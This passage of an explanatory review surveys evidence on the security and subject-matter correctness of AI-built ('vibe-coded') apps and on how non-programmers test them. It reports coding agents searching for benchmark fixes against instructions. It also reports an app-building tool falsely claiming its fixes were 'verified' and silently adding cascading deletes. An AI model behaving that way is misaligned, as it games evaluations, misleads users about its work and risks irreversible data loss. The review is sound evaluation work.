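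The largest count of flaws came from Xint, an automated security-testing product. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports 434, but 238 were in one large, established app that AI had moved to a newer design and then tried to make more secure. The other 196 were in new apps, some built from a careful specification and some from a casual request. The most common problem, with 93 cases, was a missing limit on how much of the server's capacity a visitor could use. That can crash an app or run up a large bill, but it doesn't expose anyone's data.

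Like Tenzai, Xint found few injection flaws, which it took as a sign that models had improved. Flaws that let users access other people's records made up 11% of the total in the small new apps and 28% in the large one. A model has more chances to leave out an access rule in an app with more pages and types of record, but a comparison with one large app is weak evidence for this.

### Why the rates don't compare

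*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks of increasing size: fill in the affected function, write the whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The six models tested produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%. When a vulnerability counted as avoided only if a model got all three versions right, the best score fell to 12%.

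The same code can therefore earn a 25% or a 12%, depending on the unit. The effect is much larger for whole apps, because one mistake is enough to put an app in the "insecure" column. Suppose that an app involves $n$ decisions that affect security and that the coding model gets each one wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the app has at least one flaw is then

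$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

At Veracode's failure rate of 45%, four decisions give a 91% chance of at least one flaw, the same as the share of flawed apps in the 200-app audit. But a model that gets only 5% of decisions wrong reaches 91% after 47 decisions, and one that gets 1% wrong reaches it after 240. An app with accounts, file uploads and an administrator's page could easily involve dozens of decisions. So we can't infer a model's error rate from the audit's 91%, or predict how many apps will be safe from Veracode's 55% pass rate.

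The decisions aren't independent. If they were, a model with a 25.1% success rate would get all three versions of a task right less than 2% of the time, but the best model in Wu and colleagues' test did so 12% of the time. Mistakes cluster because a model's ability or inability to recognize a particular danger tends to carry over from one decision to the next.

Counting flaws per line of code instead of per app can reverse a ranking. In the earlier version of the audit, apps with more than 100,000 lines of code had about 13 flaws each, and apps with up to 2,000 lines had about two. Per thousand lines, the small apps had 27 times as many flaws as the large ones. Someone choosing between two apps should care about flaws per app, since an attacker needs only one flaw to get in, however much harmless code surrounds it.

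| Test | What the testers graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veracode, 2026 | Single functions, four kinds of flaw | 56% secure on average |
| SusVibes tasks, run by Endor Labs, 2026 | Features in existing Python projects | 37% working and secure (best model) |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Functions, files and larger parts of projects | 25% working and secure (best model) |
| *BaxBench*, 2025 | Whole back ends | 38% working and secure (best model) |
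| Tenzai | 15 small apps from five agents | 69 flaws, or 4.6 per app |
| Xint, 2026 | New apps and one large converted app | 434 flaws, 238 of them in the large app |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | 200 live web apps | 91% with at least one flaw, 5.9 flaws per app |

The best model of early 2025 was almost certainly no more secure than the best model of September 2026, even though its result in the last column is slightly better. The researchers built each SusVibes task, and each of Wu and colleagues' tasks, around a flaw that had occurred in real software, and Wu and colleagues favoured hard cases. A typical piece of an ordinary app is probably easier to get right.

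The testers also counted different things as flaws. The 93 missing limits that Xint counted might not have qualified as flaws under the manual review in the 200-app audit. Veracode scanned for only four kinds of flaw, which did not include broken access control. Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted development and found that terms, assumed threats and methods also varied across the field.

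### How human programmers would have done

The 200-app audit has no control group of apps written by people, so it can't show that vibe coding made the apps less secure. The earlier version compared its results with figures from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a standard list of web-app security risks. In that comparison, broken access control affected 75.5% of vibe-coded apps and 3.74% of others, a twentyfold difference. The current version gives the OWASP figures for reference only, which is wise because the testing was not equally thorough. The study put each app through four AI audits and a manual review, which would find more flaws in anyone's code than the less thorough tests by the many organisations whose results OWASP pools.

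A proper comparison would require running the same audit on 200 human-written web apps of similar size and purpose. The AI part would be feasible, since in the earlier version the four audits took about 130 hours of computing time for all 200 apps. Finding the human-written apps might be harder, because they would have to be old enough to rule out AI help but still be online.

The closest to a direct comparison is an experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), which Deng and colleagues summarise. Participants with an AI assistant introduced significantly more vulnerabilities than those without one, and were more confident that their code was secure. Today's builders may well be similarly overconfident. It is harder to infer a similar difference in security, because the assistants of 2023 were far weaker than current agents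 and the participants were writing code themselves with some help.

In benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities, such as SusVibes, the original programmers would score close to zero on security by design, because the tasks come from flaws they wrote. Those programmers were usually professionals, and in many cases they were working long before coding agents existed. Fable 5.1 avoids 37% of their mistakes, so it does better than they did on those pieces of code, but the researchers chose that code because the humans had failed. Nobody has collected the opposite set, where humans were careful and a model might not be.

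Some insecure AI-generated code is copied from code that people wrote. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original program from memory, including its vulnerability. Fable 5 did this even more. On tasks like these, a model can repeat a professional's mistake word for word, and a builder who can't read code can't recognise it.

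If humans and models differ, it is most likely in the kinds of mistakes they make. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the six models did best on memory safety, where code can prevent errors by checking its own limits; 34.3% of their solutions both worked and were secure. The figure fell to 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks where the code had to withhold information that a visitor shouldn't see. The researchers point out that this last kind of task depends on a policy that appears nowhere in the code or the request. The largest group of problems in the 200-app audit also involved security rules that nobody had stated. A human programmer who works at a school would probably know that one teacher shouldn't see the records of another's pupils, though many professionals have left such databases open.

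### The sample and the AI auditors

The 200 apps are all open-source web apps on GitHub, and many of their builders may be more technical than the typical Lovable customer. Claude Code, for example, began as a command-line tool, which few teachers would use. But the researchers found similarly high rates of flaws in projects with traces of Lovable and projects with traces of Claude Code, which is some reason to expect the same from apps whose code isn't public. The sample still excludes phone apps and any project that never left its app-building service, and the reading app would probably be in the second group.

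Public code also makes flaws easier to find. Anyone on GitHub can read the comment about the unprotected sign-in page, but an attacker would have to find that page in a closed app by trial and error. The same flaw might therefore get a different exploitability rating in each case.

The manual review guards well against false alarms from the AI audits, because two people had to agree on every flaw, but it can't recover flaws that all four audits missed. Claude Code was checking apps that Claude Code had often written, and a model that fails to apply a rule when writing code may also miss the violation when reviewing it. The researchers used a second agent partly for this reason. They also tested their method against human analysis and a set of known vulnerabilities, and concluded that it was unlikely to miss many. If they are wrong, the true number of flaws is higher than 1,186, though the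 91% figure could not rise much.

Despite these problems, the audit is good evidence that live vibe-coded apps of this kind usually contain an exploitable flaw. It is much weaker evidence about how these apps compare with other software, and it doesn't measure how much harm the flaws could do.

### Whether newer models do better

The average score in Veracode's security tests of AI-generated code has hardly changed in two years, and the best score in July 2026 (68%) was slightly below the 70–72% that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models had reached by October 2025. The average is a poor guide to progress because it includes every model tested since the programme began. But six of the 11 models in the latest round scored between 50% and 53%, so the newer models haven't moved far ahead of older ones either.

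On the SusVibes tasks, by contrast, coding agents' security scores rose during 2026. In April, Compagna wrote that the agents "are not getting better at writing safe code." Two days later, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) announced the first security score above 20%. By September, the top score had almost doubled again.

| Model and the tool it ran in | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
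|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent (original 2025 study) | 61.0% | 10.5% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 in Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

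The last column matters most to a builder, who will keep asking until the app works and then publish it. The share in that column has risen unevenly, from about a sixth to over two-fifths. Opus 4.6 wrote far more working code than its predecessors but less secure code than some of them, and the share has been level across the three newest models in the table.

Cheating makes the trend harder to interpret. The projects' change histories contain the original fixes, and agents searched for them despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 4.6, running in SWE-agent, used the history in 163 of 200 tasks. Models may also have memorized a fix during training. Endor Labs removes the cases it can confirm. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this lowered Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4%. The 2025 study made no such correction, so the real improvement since then is, if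 anything, larger than the table shows.

Veracode tests models without tools, which may explain part of the disagreement. A model given only one function can't check how the rest of the program treats its output, but an agent can. In one SusVibes task, based on the home-automation program Home Assistant, the original code let anyone on the network read an error log that could contain sensitive data. Fable 5.1 read the surrounding files before changing anything, found that pages served in that way skipped the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. No other model on Endor Labs' leaderboard had solved that task securely.

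A model's score also depends on the tool it runs in. Endor Labs reported that Fable 5.0 scored 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor, a gap as large as some between model generations. Lovable and other app-building services run models in their own tools, so a high score for Claude in Claude Code doesn't show how secure an app from Lovable will be, even if the same model wrote it.

Endor Labs also tells its agents to follow security best practices, which the teacher wouldn't think to do. Wu and colleagues left security out of their main test. When they added one sentence about it, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Extra training on security tasks can also help. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports gains from it of 10.9 points on SusVibes and 4.8 on BaxBench. Using a stronger model is less dependable. When Deng and colleagues had agents repeat some of the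 original tasks, moving from a mid-range GPT-5.6 model to the strongest one made almost no difference.

A better model also doesn't fix apps that are already online. The 200 audited apps contain mistakes from the models that generated them, and those mistakes will remain until someone asks for a repair.

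## Tests of whether an app gets its subject right

The code audits tested for ways an attacker could misuse an app, so a wrong dose from a calculator would not have counted as a flaw. Testing whether an app gets its subject right requires a correct answer to compare with, and usually someone who knows the subject.

Construction safety suits this kind of test because US regulations give many of the right answers as numbers. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) had AI models write small programs for building sites, such as calculators for scaffold loads and trench walls, and checked them against the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

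The model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 requests in the voices of three kinds of user: a safety manager who cites regulations and supplies the figures, a foreman in a hurry, and a worker who leaves out figures that the calculation needs. Uddin sent every request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced 450 scripts. Uddin chose these models because people on building sites would probably use free chatbots.

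Uddin ran each script, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded it on questions such as whether the calculation followed OSHA's rules and whether the output told the user whether the situation was safe. Two software developers separately graded 90 of the scripts. Their grades closely matched the model's, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Of the 450 scripts, 384 (85.3%) ran, and 174 of those (45.3%) got the safety logic wrong. Of all the scripts, 31.6% gave no clear verdict. For example, a script might print a maximum load without indicating whether the current load exceeded it. Of the three models, GPT-4o-Mini had the highest share of scripts that ran (94.7%), but also the highest share of running scripts that were wrong (56.3%).

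Uddin calls this a silent failure, meaning the program runs normally but gives a wrong result. One example in the grading guide is a scaffold calculator that uses a safety factor of two where OSHA requires four. If a scaffold would collapse under 4,000 pounds, its load limit should be 1,000 pounds, but the calculator sets it at 2,000. A foreman who enters 1,800 pounds sees "SAFE", and the scaffold will probably hold, so he has no reason to doubt the calculator. He has lost most of the margin meant for worn planks and uneven loads, and he may not find out until the scaffold fails.

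The 45.3% comes with several caveats. In standing instructions, Uddin told the models to fill in missing figures with realistic test values, but the grading counted invented figures as a fault. The worker's requests led to invented figures in 87.3% of scripts and the safety manager's in 64.7%, but these shares partly measure how often the models followed that instruction. The instruction may also have raised the number of wrong answers, since a script with an invented soil type can easily have the wrong one. The two human graders knew code, not building safety, so their agreement doesn't show that an OSHA inspector would have given the same marks. The models were also small and are now old, and current ones would almost certainly do better, though the study doesn't measure by how much.

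### A fractions game that marks a right answer wrong

Silent failures in a children's app can be much smaller. In another invented example, a parent asks an app-building service for a fractions game for nine-year-olds. One question is 1/4 + 1/4, and the answer key lists 1/2. The coding model writes a check that compares the child's answer with the key character by character, so when a child types 2/4, which is correct, the game marks it wrong.

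A better check compares values. Two fractions $a/b$ and $c/d$ are equal when $a \times d = b \times c$. For 2/4 and 1/2, both products are 4, so the answer is right. But this check can also fail in some cases.

| The child types | Compared as text | Compared by multiplying | What a maths teacher would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2/4 | Wrong | Right | Right, perhaps with a prompt to simplify |
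| 2/8 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, with an explanation that the bottom numbers don't add |
| 0/0 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

If a child enters 0/0, both products are zero whatever the correct answer is, so a child who discovers this can win a star on every question. The check also has to reject a denominator of zero.

Entering 2/4 where the answer key has 1/2, and checking that the app marks it right, would catch the original fault. Anyone could do this in the preview without reading code, unlike checking for the missing database rule in the reading app. The hard part is thinking of the test, because the parent will probably type 1/2, as most adults would, and if the coding model writes its own tests, it may well take the answers from the same key. A primary-school teacher knows that children often leave an answer as 2/4, and that some add the bottom numbers and get 2/8. She also knows whether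 the lesson is about simplifying, in which case 2/4 isn't finished. A programmer is more likely to think of 0/0. *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding* (2026) found a similar split, in which teachers contributed knowledge of teaching and classrooms, and developers contributed methods of verification.

The child sees the same red cross for 2/4 as for 2/8. She may conclude that two quarters are not a half, or give up a method that was correct. If the app rejects unsimplified answers on four of the ten questions, a child who adds correctly but never simplifies scores six out of ten. A teacher who sees that score may give her more practice in adding, which she can already do.

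Newer models still make mistakes that this kind of testing would reveal. *FlowCheck* (2026) set out the required behavior of four ordinary apps, including a speaker scheduler and a shop with promo codes, before any code was written. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each built the apps and then changed them in three further steps. The study found 23 failures, with at least one in every app and from every system.

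### Science demonstrations that respond but teach the wrong thing

The closest large-scale test of generated teaching apps uses interactive science demonstrations, in which a student moves a slider and watches, say, a block slide down a slope. *InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 30 models detailed written plans for 150 demonstrations from a public collection by the software company Wolfram and had the models recreate them. Automated tests operated the controls and checked whether the page changed as planned. Another AI model compared screenshots of the recreations with the originals, using a checklist of scientific points.

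For the better models, about 90% of the simulated clicks and slider movements went through. But Claude Sonnet 4, the best model on the functional tests, passed only 41% of them, and no more than about 16% of any model's demonstrations passed every test. The researchers inspected 90 outputs from three models by hand and found errors of logic or science in 53% and wrong numbers or parameters in 48%. One demonstration of a weight on a spring looked very much like the original but scored 32 out of 100 for correctness because it drew the spring wrongly.

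These tests are strict, and the test scripts sometimes gave wrong results. In a check on three models' outputs, between 87% and 95% of the functional tests worked correctly. The models date from 2025 or earlier. But the plans specified every control and what it should do, which helps a model far more than a teacher's few sentences would. Chen and colleagues advise against giving generated demonstrations to learners without expert review.

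*I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 201 apps based on scientific papers. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's apps could be built and opened. A simulated click, slider movement or typed entry changed the page in 48% to 66% of them, depending on the subject. This measure could miss some working apps, because it detects changes in the page's structure, which a redrawn animation may not alter. The models also had only one attempt and no tools, whereas an app-building service can run the code and try again. An app can also respond and still be incorrect, as the fractions game would, since its red cross counts as a change to the page.

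### What researchers look for in a children's app

An app can have every fact right and still teach badly. In 2015, the psychologists Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Jennifer Zosh and their colleagues proposed four criteria for educational apps, known as the four pillars. Learning should be active, so that the child has to think and not only tap. The child should be engaged, with sounds and rewards that support the task and don't distract from it. The content should be meaningful, connected to what she knows or does in daily life. And the app should be socially interactive, through other people or through characters that respond to her. *App-based learning for kindergarten children at home (Learning4Kids)* explains that the four pillars should also serve a specific learning goal.

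Meyer, Zosh and colleagues (2021), in *How educational are “educational” apps for young children?*, turned the pillars into a scoring system. They rated 124 apps: 100 of the most popular educational apps in Google's and Apple's stores, and 24 that preschool children in another study used most. Two researchers played each app for about 20 minutes and gave it up to three points per pillar. An app that scored four or less out of 12 counted as lower quality.

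By that standard, 72 of the 124 apps (58%) were lower quality. Apps scored poorly most often on social interaction (87%), followed by engagement (76%), active learning (73%) and meaningful learning (64%). Only seven apps scored above eight. Half of the paid apps and 64% of the free ones were in the lower-quality group, a difference that could be due to chance. But free apps scored significantly worse on engagement, mainly because of advertising and constant rewards.

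That is a low baseline. A teacher's own app might beat it because it probably has no adverts, but it might do worse in other respects. The reading app asks a child to hear a word and tap a picture, which is a constrained task and would probably earn one point for active learning. The teacher also asked for bigger stars, and Meyer and colleagues give stars covering the screen as an example of excessive reward. Stars aren't always a fault, however. The apps in *Digital Compensation?*, which their designers based on the four pillars, award stars for correct answers, and experts rated some of them highly.

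The scores measure the apps' design, but not whether their content is true or what children learned. The ratings date from 2018 and 2019, so they cover apps that children used before vibe coding rather than those in stores today.

### Whether pupils learn from AI teaching

The best results for AI-generated teaching come from tutors that experts set up. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, Eedi's maths platform offered a written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

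The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with at most two characters changed. Google and Eedi report five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts, and nothing harmful. But the tutors found those errors by reviewing the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count excludes any mistakes they approved without noticing. They made most of their edits for other reasons, most commonly pacing, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience.

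Pupils who had worked with LearnLM got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The gap between LearnLM and human tutors could be from 1.4 points in the humans' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. The trial is good evidence that a specialised model under constant supervision can teach maths about as well as a tutor. A fractions game that a parent makes with AI has no such supervisor. It would also usually lack the information LearnLM received with each question, including an explanation of the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer.

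*StudentBench* (2026) used much less guidance. Its AI tutors worked from two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for live teaching. They decided what to teach and wrote their own practice problems and answer keys. Students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, gained as much from them as from human tutors, within a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation. This is the strongest evidence here that a simply built AI tutor can work, but these students would be far more likely than a nine-year-old to question a wrong answer key. In a separate part of the study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons between AI-written lesson plans, which measured their preferences but not the plans' error rate.

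Students can do well with a tool without learning from it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) collected experiments that tested students afterwards without AI. In one, 452 programming students in Munich did an exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor or with neither. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the group without AI. In another, 759 secondary pupils in Nigeria practised English with a chatbot or had no AI, and the chatbot group gained 0.24 standard deviations on an English test and 0.21 on the regular school exam. A builder therefore can't tell from high scores in her own app whether it helps users learn more than they would without it.

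Research on generated games and stories mostly hasn't tested whether they get their subject right. *GamED.AI* (2026) describes a system that generates learning games and automatically checks their structure. Its developers warn that the checks don't cover factual accuracy and call the system "not a proven pedagogical intervention". In *AI-Generated Interactive Fiction for Educational Use* (2026), people in higher education played generated science stories and rated them for clarity, coherence and engagement, so a story could score well and still contain a mistake.

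No published study has measured what children learn from apps that non-experts vibe-coded or how often such apps teach something false, and nobody has published four-pillar ratings of them. Accuracy would not be hard to study. Teachers could work through a few hundred published games and record every wrong answer key, but they would first have to find the games, and many are probably behind private links.

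### A fluid calculator that passes its own tests

Health calculators have the same weakness, with more at stake. *From correct arithmetic to clinical safety* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a fault in a pediatric fluid calculator. Ahmed, who works at a medical school in Somalia, built it alone as a prototype for research and teaching, not for treating patients. Ahmed doesn't say that AI wrote the code.

One part covers diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that dehydrates a child. Doctors estimate how much fluid the child has lost and replace it gradually. Many children have already had a quick dose of fluid, called a bolus, which the calculator always subtracts from the amount still to give. As Ahmed reads the British guideline, subtracting it is right for a routine first bolus but wrong for one given to treat shock.

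Take Ahmed's example of a 20 kg child who is 1,000 mL short and has had two boluses for shock, each of 10 mL per kilogram. That makes 400 mL. Under the guideline the child still needs 1,000 mL, but the calculator subtracts the boluses:

$$1000 - 2 \times (10 \times 20) = 600 \text{ mL}.$$

The result is 40% too low, even though the arithmetic is correct. The calculator's automatic tests check the sums, but they can't catch this fault if whoever wrote them misread the guideline in the same way as whoever wrote the rule. A second programmer would probably miss it too without reading the guideline. Ahmed found it by comparing the whole guideline with the calculator's logic, and describes this as a clinical task, not a coding one. The proposed remedy is review by at least two clinicians who did not build the tool. No one has independently checked Ahmed's own reading of the guideline.

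Calculators made by experts can also give wrong results without warning. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audited a well-known set of 55 medical calculators that researchers use to test AI models, and found more than 20 errors. Some were typos that silently set part of a patient's risk score to zero. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* found that three chatbots generally advised unsafe doses of local anaesthetic. The same researchers had earlier found that most existing calculators for these drugs could also allow excessive doses.

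A carefully designed calculator can prevent many mistakes. In *Evaluation of the Impact of a Mobile App (LoAD Calc)*, 50 anaesthetists worked out maximum doses for ten written cases each. Under the full dosing rules, 79.2% of the answers were overdoses without the app, compared with 12.0% with it. This supports letting clinicians build tools they lack, provided that someone tests the answers.

Some people have already published medical calculators written with AI. Webb (2025), in *Rapid Design and Deployment of a Pediatric Antibiotic and Sepsis Calculator*, describes a free tool that suggests antibiotics and doses for children. A project with physician oversight built and launched it in nine days. The abstract reports about 800 page views from 500 visitors in a month, but not how many of the doses were right. For *Codeless Development of a Customized SMILE Nomogram Using a Large Language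 Model*, researchers had ChatGPT-4 derive formulas for laser eye surgery from patient data and turn them into a web calculator. They did none of the coding or mathematics themselves. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi (2026), in *The VIBE-HI framework*, say the data covered 1,268 eyes and describe the result as clinically validated.

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi reported in July 2026 that neither the research literature nor the US regulator's database of medical-device incidents contained a peer-reviewed case of harm traced to a vibe-coded clinical tool. They think the most likely reason is that such tools are new, and they call for long-term studies of outcomes and a count of the tools in use. Harm would also be hard to trace. If a doctor gave a child too little fluid because of a web page's calculator, the incident report might well include the volume and the doctor's name but not the calculator.

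## Studies of non-programmers building and checking apps

Builders can sometimes catch their own mistakes. Ahmed, who built the fluid calculator alone, also found its fault. Often nobody but the builder looks at an app before it goes online. In several studies, researchers have watched builders at work or asked them how they test.

### What builders report and what recordings show

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 people without programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code, and leaned towards agreeing that it is often flawed and can look correct while hiding deeper problems. But about 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and only the untrained group included people who said they never do.

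When something went wrong, untrained builders were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Programming practice seems to explain much of the difference between the groups. Once the researchers accounted for how long and how much people had been coding, with and without AI, group membership no longer predicted how often they checked. People who spent more time programming without AI checked more, and 46% of the untrained group never programmed without it.

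All three groups tended to agree that they test or review AI-written code carefully, but these answers are self-reported, and people may mean different things by "checking". A professional may mean reading every change, while a teacher may mean tapping through the preview.

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 YouTube videos on vibe coding. Seven showed people building software, with about 16 hours of footage and 254 prompts. One streamer, who wasn't a professional programmer, worked for nearly five hours without opening a file. Of this person's 79 prompts, 43 contained error messages copied from the screen, including 31 in a row, over about an hour, that contained nothing else.

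Chou and colleagues call repeating a request without adding information "rolling the dice." Nearly 40% of this streamer's prompts did this. The streamer also asked the AI to judge its own work, with questions such as "Is this error important? Do we need to fix it?" Someone who can't understand the error has little choice but to ask, and the answer comes from the same system that wrote the faulty code.

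Some of the professionals tested quite differently. One tried combinations of the on-screen options after adding a feature, and asked the AI whether another feature would create a security hole. Another saw that all the automated tests had passed and suspected that the AI had written them to pass. But a third professional, making a game partly outside their field, never read the code and repeated requests about as often as the untrained streamer.

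Only two of the seven people filmed building software were non-professionals, and some of the carelessness was for show. One professional told viewers they would accept every change without reading it because they were "full out vibe coding". The videos are good evidence that people build this way, but they don't show how many do.

### Teachers and experts with half an hour each

For *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding*, Jiaju Lin and Ellen Wenting Zou of Pennsylvania State University observed 15 trainee teachers, 13 working teachers and 10 experts who regularly program with AI. The teachers had no programming background. Participants had 30 minutes to build an educational web app while sharing their screens and thinking aloud. The teachers chose what to build, and the experts worked from requirements that teachers had written.

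The teachers paid close attention to how an app would feel to a child. One rejected red feedback for young children because it looked too much like an error message. Another asked for slower animations and more encouraging responses. A third decided that an app meant for lessons should be used for after-school work instead, because her pupils would lose patience if it responded slowly.

They tested the apps' functions much more lightly, and almost entirely by hand. One trainee said, "I didn't try all the wrong answers", and had only checked that the first question led to the next. Someone who tested the fractions game that way would not see it reject 2/4, which is a correct answer. A teacher who dislikes red feedback might have the red cross replaced with a friendly "try again", but the game would still reject 2/4.

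The experts didn't read the code line by line either. They divided the app into parts and tested each one separately, and some had written down beforehand what each stage had to achieve. They also had the AI generate test cases for the most common ways of using the app. One expert complained that reviewing had become harder because poor code used to stand out, but now all of it was "so clean and formal" that errors were difficult to spot. Some of the teachers also looked at the code, but its complexity overwhelmed them.

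A few teachers dealt with their uncertainty by building something simpler. One trainee had imagined an AI tutor for every student but settled for a course with several modules. Participants said afterwards that the first idea seemed too complex and that they wouldn't know how to build or test an AI tutor. Leaving out a feature they can't test is a sensible precaution, but builders will take it only if they realise the feature needs testing. The study doesn't report anyone dropping a feature because it would store pupils' names.

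Lin and Zou also had two annotators rate each teacher's app by what it did to an existing classroom activity.

| Builders | Replaced a routine | Improved on it | Transformed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trainee teachers | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 13 working teachers | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| All 28 | 13 | 14 | 1 |

A weekly reading check with automatic marking counted as a replacement. The one app that transformed an activity was a history game in which students work together to simulate a great crash. The ratings don't measure whether an app works or gets its facts right, so a reading check with a wrong answer key would still count as a replacement.

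A study of this size can show how teachers test their apps, but not how often those apps contain mistakes. Thirty minutes left the teachers little time to try wrong answers, and they might take more care before sending a link to 28 families. The experts also used tools they knew well, while the teachers all used one platform chosen for them, so some of the difference may come from the tools. Lin and Zou didn't count the faults in the finished apps or study how the apps worked in classrooms.

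### A school-trips app with 56 hours of testing

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how Cristina Mancas, a teacher in Bucharest, made an app for managing school trips. The app records pupils' names, birth dates, classes and payments, and it took her far longer than half an hour to make. She teaches pupils aged 6 to 11 and has no background in software development, but she had completed an online Google course on AI and was skilled in the database program Microsoft Access. Her co-author, Christian Mancas of Ovidius University, has written a textbook on database design and used to build her apps for her. This time he added four technical requirements to her description and tested the database, while she tested how the app behaved.

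Google AI Studio, Google's tool for building apps with its Gemini models, produced a first version in about seven minutes. The two then tested it for more than 24 hours and found many faults. The calendar on the pupils' form blocked birth dates before 2013, as she had asked, but the app accepted any date typed by hand, even one in the future. It also accepted a class trip dated in the year 1. In two tables, the headings were shifted one column to the left, so the figures appeared under the wrong headings. A list of pupils who owed money left out their birth dates, so nobody could tell two pupils with the same name apart.

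Most of this was visible on the screen to someone who looked for it. She had written down the app's rules in detail, so she could try to break each one. A builder who had asked only for "an app for school trips" would have had no rules to test, and might have tried only the calendar, which worked.

In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) describe sending the tool their findings. It replied that everything was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled", but the new version still accepted birth dates in the future, a fault they had already reported. A user who believed that reply would have shared the app with the fault still in it. After they sent a second list of faults, the tool again reported that it had completed and verified every correction, but some were still missing.

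The pair needed three versions and more than 56 hours before they shared the app with the teacher's colleagues. The tool accounted for three hours and 19 minutes of that time. The teacher did about 80% of the testing and correcting described in the second paper, which is good evidence that a determined teacher can find and remove many faults without reading code.

The most dangerous fault was in the other 20%. Christian Mancas exported the database and found that every link between tables had a rule to delete dependent records automatically. If someone deleted a county, the database would also delete its towns, their schools and tourist sights, the schools' classes, and those classes' trips and enrolments. One click could remove hundreds of records from seven other tables. Nobody had asked for this rule, and the tool had added it without notice. A teacher who deleted a county entered by mistake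 would see one row disappear and might not notice the other deletions for weeks.

He asked the tool to remove the rule from the exported script, and it replied that it had changed the export function. That reply doesn't show what the live app does when someone deletes a county.

Neither paper reports a test of who could open the app or read the pupils' records. One of the four technical requirements was for a program that only one user could access. The tool built a website instead, and the pair published it so that several people could test it at once. The pupils in the first version were invented, but colleagues who use the app to manage real trips will have to enter real pupils' details.

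The pair also set out their testing method as an algorithm. The builder tests every item in the written description and every feature the tool has added, sends back whatever fails, and repeats this until nothing fails. They say the process always ends, but they count giving up, or accepting the remaining bugs as features, as an ending. A more serious weakness is that the builder would never test for a missing access rule, because it appears in neither the description nor the added features. Over half of the flaws in the 200-app audit were missing protections of this kind, which the request hadn't mentioned.

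The pair call the final app "nearly perfect and bug-free", which may well be true of the functions they tested, but getting there took a trained and patient teacher working with a database specialist. Deng and colleagues observe that many coding agents leave security review to the user, even when the user has done little of the technical work, and that non-experts can't supply the safeguards on their own.

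### How much training helps

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested whether education affects how well people build apps with AI. They asked 100 university students in Zurich to copy a working app, add features to another, and copy a third whose labels didn't reveal its purpose. The students described what they wanted to the model Claude Sonnet 4, tried the result and asked for changes, but never saw the code. A grader scored the apps feature by feature without knowing who had made them. The students also took tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning.

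The average app score was 0.45 out of 1. It correlated with computer-science results at $r = 0.39$ and with writing at $r = 0.29$. Together, the two skills accounted for about 21% of the variation between students. The standard deviation of the app scores was 0.19, so a student one standard deviation above average in computer science would be expected to score higher by about

$$0.39 \times 0.19 \approx 0.07,$$

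or 0.52 instead of 0.45. After the researchers allowed for general reasoning, the correlation with computer science fell to 0.28 but remained significant. The one with writing fell to 0.19, which could be due to chance.

Computer-science knowledge helps even when the code is hidden, though only moderately. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that it may teach people to break a problem into parts, as the experts in Lin and Zou's study did. But students who used language models more frequently did slightly worse ($r = -0.26$), perhaps because weaker writers rely on them more.

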